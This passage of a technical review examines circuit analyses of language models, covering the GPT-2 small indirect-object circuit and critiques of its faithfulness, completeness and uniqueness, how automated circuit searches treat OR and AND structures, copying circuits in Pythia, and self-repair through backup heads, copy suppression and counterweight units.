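| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record which word came before it |
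| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends to one destination while holding the other heads' outputs fixed. The substituted value comes from a prompt with three unrelated names, so nothing in that prompt indicates who should receive the drink. They first patched the path from each head to the logits. This identified the name movers, which lowered the logit difference when patched, and the negative name movers, which raised it. Patching the paths into the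 name movers then identified the S-inhibition heads, and further steps led back to the early layers.

Other experiments support the roles in the table. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. The S-inhibition heads send two signals about "John", one for which name it is and one for where it first appeared. When Wang and colleagues altered these signals separately, the logit difference stayed close to

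2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. Similarly, t is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for an inverted one. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". This is better evidence about the mechanism than an ablation score because it shows that changing the signal can shift the answer in either direction by a predictable amount.

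Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over the prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging within each template preserved the grammar and removed the information about which name repeats. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

However, they left every MLP block intact. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those blocks together made the model unable to do the task. They therefore showed that 26 heads together with 12 MLP blocks are sufficient, and they don't explain what the MLP blocks contribute. They describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model's heads, but they get this figure by counting each head separately at every token position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144.

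The circuit also failed the hardest completeness test. When the researchers knocked out random subsets of it, or all the heads of one type, the circuit and the model still scored about the same. But when they searched for the subsets that would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the model's whole logit difference. Faithfulness alone would also have favored a worse explanation, a simpler circuit with about half as many heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26 heads did, but random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete.

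The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

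### Doubts about the 87%

Makou and colleagues summarise several later critiques. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the method used to ablate the rest of the model, and that a good average can hide failures on individual prompts. Shi and colleagues (2024) reported that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that, despite its good average, the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some benign inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that these circuits fall into families by prompt template. The same name mover could carry different signals in different families.

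The choice of ablation affects a circuit's size as well as its score. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen and colleagues looked for indirect-object circuits with ACDC, an automated method that works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. With the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 connections when the deleted ones carried values from a different prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. Accuracy was similar, at 91% and 88%. Values from another prompt still carry information, such as that the text is in English and that a name should come next, which the circuit has to supply itself when the deleted connections carry zeros. A circuit's apparent size therefore depends partly on how much information the deleted connections still provide.

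### Why a search drops one branch of an OR

Automated searches have a more basic problem. Hang Chen and colleagues analyse it in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* using the three gates from the toy model of two paths, where they call the sum an ADDER gate. Most searches work by noising. They start from a normal run and replace the values carried by connections, or edges, with values from a corrupted prompt.

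Suppose edges A and B feed an OR gate and the search tests A first. B still keeps the gate on, so the output doesn't change and the search deletes A. When it then tests B, nothing else keeps the gate on, so the output collapses and the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A.

Other search methods can also miss redundant edges. Gradient methods estimate each edge's effect while everything else is intact, so A and B both look useless and the search can miss both. Another method trains a mask, a set of on-off switches for all the edges, with a penalty for each edge it keeps. The trained mask tends to keep only one of A and B, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

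Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the reverse procedure, denoising, for OR-like structures. It finds both branches of an OR gate but can miss inputs to an AND gate.

| Gate | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One or none |
| OR | One or none | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

Hang Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising and combine the results. They classify an edge found only by noising as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as part of an ADDER gate. This requires two searches, whereas testing every combination of edges would be infeasible.

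They checked the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. At AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. At OR gates, removing one had little effect, and at ADDER gates the second removal added substantially to the damage. OR gates almost always joined heads of the same type in Wang and colleagues' classification, while AND gates usually joined heads of different types. One would expect this pattern if the OR branches are spare copies of one function.

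On all three tasks tested, deleting a circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance more than deleting an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The combined search also found more consistent circuits across random seeds. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs of the combined search differed by fewer edges than two runs of noising alone: about 90 fewer with trained masks, 22 fewer with ACDC and 5 fewer with a gradient method.

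The combined search does not improve faithfulness, and Hang Chen and colleagues concede that this makes its advantage hard to demonstrate. If one of the two searches returns many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will also be mislabeled as AND or OR. The proportion of each gate varied greatly with the search method, so nobody can yet use these counts to say how much of the model consists of interchangeable branches.

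### Two subgraphs with perfect scores

Xi Chen and colleagues set out to find circuits for the same task that differ as much as possible. They trained masks on GPT-2 small and set every edge outside the mask to zero. Each edge e has a trainable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the mask favours keeping it. After finding one subgraph, they searched for another by minimising

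fidelity loss + λₛ × sparsity + λ_c × completeness loss + λₒ × overlap

where

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges chosen in earlier searches, and the λs are weights. The overlap term penalises reusing an edge. The completeness term favours subgraphs whose removal ruins the model's performance.

On the indirect-object task, Xi Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both produced the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 of their 2,351 combined edges. On eight other tasks or groups of tasks, pairs of subgraphs shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. The researchers conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for one task, all active when it runs normally.

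They describe the overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice that. The densities they report imply a graph of about 32,500 edges, so two random subsets of these sizes would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46

edges. The overlap is twice this even though the search penalised it. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds chose 897 and 971 edges and shared 292 of them, about 11 times the 27 expected by chance. So when the search is free to choose, it strongly prefers certain edges.

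The same is true of a larger experiment with 20 runs. With the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every run, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Adding runs can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so the shrinking intersection doesn't by itself support Xi Chen and colleagues' claim that the runs don't converge on a common core. Twenty random subsets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together would cover about 14,300 edges. The actual runs covered about half as many, and the edges common to all of them were enough for over 90% accuracy by themselves.

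The subgraphs also keep a much larger share of the components than of the edges. A uses 68% of the graph's nodes and B uses 73%, counting a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes. The two sets of nodes overlap by 64%, compared with 4% for the edges, so A and B differ mainly in how they connect largely the same parts. A subgraph that keeps under 4% of the edges but two-thirds of the nodes does little to help explain a behaviour in terms of a few components.

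### Are A and B independent?

When Xi Chen and colleagues ran everything except A, accuracy was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This remainder still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. If A and B were separate mechanisms, each able to do the task, the model should still have done it without A, as the OR gate still works without one of its paths.

One explanation is that B needs the 96 edges it shares with A. The other is that B's remaining edges would still suffice alone, but the tens of thousands of extra edges in the remainder interfere with them. Running B without the shared edges, and with everything else still at zero, would distinguish the two. A similar experiment favours the first explanation. When Xi Chen and colleagues deleted three particular edges from the subgraphs they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%.

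Interference could still partly explain this, especially because the completeness term trained the search to pick edges whose removal breaks the model. But under either explanation, B works only after the researcher has disabled nearly everything else along with A, so it is not a working alternative when A alone is removed from the full model.

The number of different solutions also depends on how much a circuit must reproduce. Xi Chen and colleagues ran a second mask-training method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of indirect-object circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuit only had to give the right answer, and by 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. Choosing between two names is a weak constraint that many subgraphs can satisfy.

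They also give a mathematical argument for non-uniqueness. If each edge adds roughly independently to the output, the number of possible subgraphs can exceed the number of distinguishable outputs, so some very different subgraphs must have nearly the same effect. They prove that two subgraphs can agree with each other, but they assume that both also agree with the full model. Counting possible subgraphs also can't establish which of them the model relies on.

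### The three-edge core

Xi Chen and colleagues started from the 11 edges common to all 20 runs and searched for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head, then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the chain chose the right name 86.7% of the time. They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model.

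| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but it doesn't follow that the core is dispensable. If two paths are joined by OR, the circuit still works after losing either path, but not after losing both. Removing two of about 32,500 edges reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 31%. On its face, this is strong evidence that the model depends on a very small part of the network.

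The pattern is hard to explain, though. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them should block it, and a second cut should make little difference. The damage must involve the other routes by which these components affect the output. At 31%, the model favours the repeated name rather than choosing at random, so some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves (spoofing). Repeating the experiment with mean or resampled values would help show how much.

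The head in the chain is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues classified as a negative name mover. In the full model, it lowers the correct name's score relative to the wrong one, so it is also unclear how a chain that ends in this head can choose the right name.

A likely answer is that the chain supplies only the head's values. The head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend to all tokens equally. It would then lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would come out ahead. This is an inference from the wiring and the head's known role, and could be tested by examining the head's attention when the chain runs alone. If it is right, the chain solves the task by a shortcut, using a head that works against the correct answer in the intact model.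 A trained mask can evidently find a path that produces a behaviour even when the model normally produces that behaviour another way.

Xi Chen and colleagues also argue that the model can do without the whole core. When they barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no subgraph with over 80% accuracy on the full task. But when they split the prompts by name order, into those like "Mary and John … John" and those like "John and Mary … John", the search found sparse, working subgraphs. They infer that the core seems indispensable only because the full task combines the two kinds of prompt.

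But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. The answer is always the first name in the first group and the second name in the second group, so a circuit could get every prompt right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting that either name repeats. When the two orders are mixed, a circuit has to identify the right name, so success on the separate groups is weak evidence about whether the core is needed for the original task.

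### 75 circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a similar observation. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They studied literal copying, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three independent samples in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

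Circuits from separate samples of the same band differed in their edges almost as much as circuits from different bands did. In Pythia 1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Despite the differences within a band, a circuit found on one sample did equally well on another sample from the same band.

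To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the edges found for only one band. If those extra edges were specialised, they should raise accuracy mainly on their own band. In Pythia 1.4B, they raised it by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. The transfer figure in the table is the second gain divided by the first, about 97%.

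| Model | Overlap of repeated runs | Transfer of band-specific edges | Circuit accuracy recovered by the universal core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79.5% | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 58.9% | 92.6% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 44.6% | 96.4% | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 47.8% | 94.4% | 44.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 38.5% | 97.0% | 13.7% |

The universal core becomes less adequate as models grow. But when Makou and colleagues relaxed the rule to include every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, the core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The band-specific edges alone scored zero, and only about 1% of them reappeared in all three samples. The search probably picked most of them by chance from several edges that would have worked equally well.

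Two other experiments strengthen this interpretation. In the first, the residual stream at the final position was replaced with the stream from a prompt in another frequency band. Models above 70 million parameters then produced the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, so the later layers can read the stream the same way whichever band it comes from. In the second, small transformers were trained to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Direct ablations confirmed that the two methods used different components in six of these models. In those six, edges specific to one method gave no benefit for the other under the same analysis. This shows that the test can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is clear.

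A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, in which a model must choose between "is" and "are", gave broadly similar results. But Makou and colleagues tested only narrow tasks in one family of fairly small models. Their circuits' accuracy also depends on the values they substituted for the missing edges. Under zero ablation, which replaces those values with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance, so these circuits are sufficient only when the missing edges carry resampled values from the rest of the network.

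### Scoring by edges or by components

Two researchers can run the same circuit and get very different scores because they keep different connections. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected. If the search selected any of a component's outgoing edges, source-level scoring keeps all of them. For example, if a circuit contains only the edge from one head to one MLP block, source-level scoring also lets that head send its normal output to every other later component.

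Makou and colleagues scored the universal core at both the edge level and the source level. In Pythia 1.4B, its accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in Pythia 70M. Someone using the looser source-level method on the largest model would have concluded that the core was almost a complete explanation, even though the search had left out most of the connections responsible for its score.

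Most circuit studies score whole components. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept or removed whole heads at particular token positions, so their 87% may partly reflect connections that their account doesn't describe. Any inflation may be much smaller than 85 points, since that figure comes from a seriously incomplete core. Scoring whole components is useful for finding which heads to study, but it can't validate a claim about what each head passes to which others.

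### Competing mechanisms or one mechanism

The two 2026 papers agree that repeated searches return different edges and that one discovered circuit shouldn't count as the only circuit for a task. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from how they define a core. The core of 11 edges includes only edges found in all 20 runs, while the core that recovers 99% of performance includes edges found in at least three of the five conditions. Under the stricter rule, the core for copying in Pythia 1.4B is also inadequate. Applying a majority rule to the 20 indirect-object runs would make the comparison fairer. Those runs concentrate on relatively few edges, which suggests that they would have a substantial core too.

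The two searches also differed, because Xi Chen and colleagues penalised overlap and Makou and colleagues did not. The absence of distinct mechanisms in the copying experiments therefore doesn't rule out subgraphs with little overlap in the same models. Copying common tokens and copying rare ones are also unlikely to require different mechanisms, whereas a model can choose between names by tracking repetition, position or frequency.

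The papers disagree about what the variety of circuits implies about the model. Xi Chen and colleagues infer from low overlap and high accuracy that the model has several competing mechanisms. Makou and colleagues show that circuits can have low overlap and still perform the same computation, so comparing edges is not enough to support that inference. Their own results fit either a model with several independent pathways or a single computation that many subgraphs can approximate. They say that deciding between these would require targeted ablation of multiple circuits. In the closest existing experiment, researchers removed A, and B did not keep the model working.

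## What other parts do when one is ablated

When a component is ablated, later components often partly compensate. This self-repair can make a component look redundant in an ablation test even though the intact model relies on it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit for indirect object identification. The model's three name mover heads copy the right name, such as "Mary", to the output. They ablated all three at once to see whether they had missed other heads that do the same job, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that wrote the answer directly to the output, and called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

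Only four of these eight heads behave much like name movers in the intact model, so the eight are not simply spare copies. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the backups respond when the three name movers are ablated. On the paper's prompts, the ablation lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response partly compensates for the ablation. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct effect, perhaps because other components compensated for the freezing.

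As a group, these heads are therefore neither pure backups nor duplicates. They already contributed 0.57 before anything failed, then roughly tripled their contribution.

### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla design and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated all the attention heads in one layer at a time by substituting values from other prompts.

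They compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with its total effect, which is the change in that logit when they ablated the layer and recomputed all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in later components:

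compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The sum includes every attention layer and MLP block after the ablated one. For layers in the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that added 1 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.3.

Some of the compensation came from other attention layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

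The rest of the compensation came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer. When an attention layer that promotes that answer is ablated, these blocks suppress it less. They do almost all the compensating when layer 23 is ablated, while attention layers play a larger role when an earlier layer is ablated.

Layer 23 also had the most regular response, with compensation explaining 92% of the variance, though this is not the share of the loss it restored. For every layer after layer 13, compensation restored only part of the loss on average.

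### Measuring self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, as well as Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model. Their measure is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with a value from unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

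Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair in many later layers across the models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect was not clearly related to the damage from ablation.

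This measure covers only what a head adds directly to the output. It says little about heads that mainly supply information to other heads.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream shorter. The factor falls to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive

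Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The repair is 0.29, close to that in the earlier example, even though no later component has changed its output.

The replacement value matters here too. Ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on 91% of the tested tokens with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could even raise the correct token's logit. Across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

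They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and adds −0.7x. Ablating P also removes N's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. N's partial cancellation of P's effect is called erasure, and the loss of that cancellation when P is ablated is called anti-erasure.

A few neurons can do a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that contributed most varied by token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, in ways that partly cancelled out.

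Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already explained one case of anti-erasure in detail. It involves head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to it and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

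McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. On indirect-object prompts, earlier layers predict the correct name, so the head suppresses the right answer. When the name movers are ablated, the head has less to suppress.

The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed this ablation. The backups also repaired some of the loss by a different mechanism. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Ablation reverses both effects, so the backups add more to the name's logit and the negative heads subtract less.

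### Varying the dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, one with a component's signal present and one with it disrupted, so it can't distinguish a later unit that switches on when the signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

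Their models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one fact. They found a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly affected the answer, then moved the core's activation from its value on one statement towards its value on the partner. The position between these values is set by the dose, λ, which is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the halfway point, where the true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 when the signal is fully inverted.

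In their account, a later unit's contribution to the right answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit is called a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

Take a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Dose λ | State of the core's signal | Unit's contribution |
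|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −2 |
| 0.5 | Half strength | −0.5 |
| 0 | Removed | 1 |
| −1 | Inverted | 4 |

The unit follows the same rule throughout, although the first and third rows alone might suggest that a backup had switched on. If the core's direct effect was 5, removing its signal changes the total from 5 − 2 = 3 to 0 + 1 = 1. The output falls by 2 instead of 5, so self-repair is 3, the size of γ.

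### Evidence for standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Inverting its signal reduced the models' ability to separate true from false statements by 53% to 57%, which the researchers describe as the core's share of the effect. But inverting a signal changes it more than removing it does. If the output responds roughly linearly, removal would reduce that ability by only about half as much.

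Of the 81 later units examined, including 54 single MLP neurons, 68 responded reliably to the core. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines, fitted to three doses, explained 65% to 91% of the variance in new measurements at two doses in between, depending on the model.

Later units also tended to respond more strongly when the direction the core writes in matched a direction they read. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this match from the weights alone, so the correlation is good evidence that the connection exists before any ablation.

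In GPT-2 small, researchers varied the signal from two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the rule, and all seven counteracted the change in signal. Five of these were backup name movers, and one was a name mover. Another head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7.

### Counterweights or backups

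This is strong evidence that some apparent repair comes from connections that are active in normal operation, but weaker evidence that all self-repair does. The main experiments cover one true/false task with a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for the whole model.

The linear rule holds only within the normal range, from λ = 1 to −1, and the response levels off beyond it. Even within this range, interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at new doses better than the fitted lines did. The results support a smooth, roughly proportional response more than an exactly linear one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out units that don't respond to the core in normal operation and activate only after an ablation.

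Part of the disagreement is about names. A unit with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing in the normal run and 3 once the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. The name matters less than whether the response is gradual or starts suddenly at some threshold. When Gong and colleagues ablated more of the name movers, the backups' response grew, which favours a gradual response.

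The halfway dose may also miss some backup behaviour. It removes the difference between the two names but keeps whatever the two prompts share, perhaps including a signal that some name has been copied. If so, a backup that responds only when no name has been copied would hardly react.

This could help explain why head 10.7's slope in the dose results is seven times as large as the next largest, although McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for only 39% of self-repair. They also found that most backup heads respond largely to something other than the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the name.

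Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron between two natural values, which may shorten the residual stream less than replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text, as Rushing and Nanda did.

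Ahmad and colleagues may also have explained some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. Any replacement value amounts to some dose, but the experimenter usually doesn't choose that dose. A value from a random prompt might leave the signal almost intact or invert it. Even replacing name movers with their mean output, which averages close to λ = 0, put one of the two outside the normal range for 40% of prompt pairs.

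### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair using an exact accounting identity:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct effect lost from the ablated heads, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation. Ablating ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from reduced suppression (R) and 0.51 from other components (B).

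They then compared six Pythia models on indirect-object prompts. In each model, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove a direct effect of about 0.8 logits. They repeated the test with the main backup heads frozen at their normal outputs, then with the suppressing heads frozen too. A negative loss in the table means the model's score improved.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss at output | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, both frozen |
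|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. This is partly because the larger models had less suppression to release. Suppression equaled about 25% of the normal logit difference in the 410M model, but only 5% in the 12B model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues counted just two suppressing heads in every model, so they may have missed suppression spread over more heads in the larger ones. Including any such heads would change how the repair is divided between R and B, but not the total repair.

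Freezing the backups still increased the loss by 0.30 logits in the largest model, so repair isn't unique to small models, though ablation results from GPT-2 small may exaggerate how much large models repair. Factors other than size also matter, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task.

Self-repair can also hide damage from compression. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in the 410M model at very low precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the output fell by only 0.54. An engineer who looked only at the output would underestimate the damage to those heads and might wrongly expect a larger model to tolerate the same compression.

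### What circuit searches miss

Ablating components one at a time can understate the importance of both a main component and its backup, as it can with the two paths of an OR gate. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair in circuit searches, which only need to identify the important components. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so a very important component should still stand out. Their argument is reasonable for large effects on ordinary text, but less reassuring where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

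Gong and colleagues propose a way to find the missing backups. They ablate a known set of main components, then measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining component. In the toy OR gate, with A as the known component, B scores 1 and an idle component scores 0.

In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the method started by ablating other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The method therefore detects backups for particular heads, not just heads that matter more whenever the model is damaged.

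The incompleteness score here measures how differently a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced this score from 0.47 to 0.24. A rival method reduced it further, to 0.18, but ablating the heads it chose matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely. A circuit can therefore score well on one completeness test without including the right components. The first method requires researchers to know the main components already, and on a wider set of mechanisms its scores agreed only weakly with measured repair.

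Searches can also leave out components that oppose the answer. The simpler circuit, which was more faithful than Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, left out all the backup and negative name movers. Some of these heads push toward the answer and others push against it, so some of the errors from leaving them out may have cancelled.

In the earlier counterweight example, the core alone contributes 5, while the core and the counterweight together contribute 3. Both totals favour the right answer, so the core is sufficient on a test that checks only which answer scores highest. But someone relying on a circuit that contains only the core would overstate the model's confidence and predict a loss of 5 from removing the core's signal, when the real loss is 2.

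Unlike a pure backup, a counterweight therefore belongs in a complete explanation even of normal operation.

### Why training might produce these components

A model in ordinary use never has its heads ablated, so it is unclear why training would prepare it for that. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training updates might occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

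Copy suppression could be useful even in a model whose components never fail. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the penalty by about 0.01, but lowering p from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by about 0.69. A component that restrains overconfident guesses can therefore reduce the average penalty, even if it often lowers the correct token's probability. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, though they caution that this may not be why the head formed.

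They also suggest that such heads develop to correct earlier layers that copy words too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some support for this. It traces heads that suppress the repeated name back through the training of three models. When the smallest model was most often wrong, its suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name. A thousand training steps later, as the model began to improve, the head gave it 85%.

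Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found a related pattern in the four smaller Pythia models. The preference for the right name rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell. During training, suppression was generally stronger when this overshoot was larger. They didn't intervene in training, so they can't say whether the overshoot caused the suppression.

The backups may also have a use in the intact model, where Rushing and Nanda saw backup name movers copying names in other text. They suggest that many layers refine a provisional answer in the residual stream where possible. An early head might copy a name and write a signal that it has done so, and later heads would then copy the name only if that signal were missing. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names.

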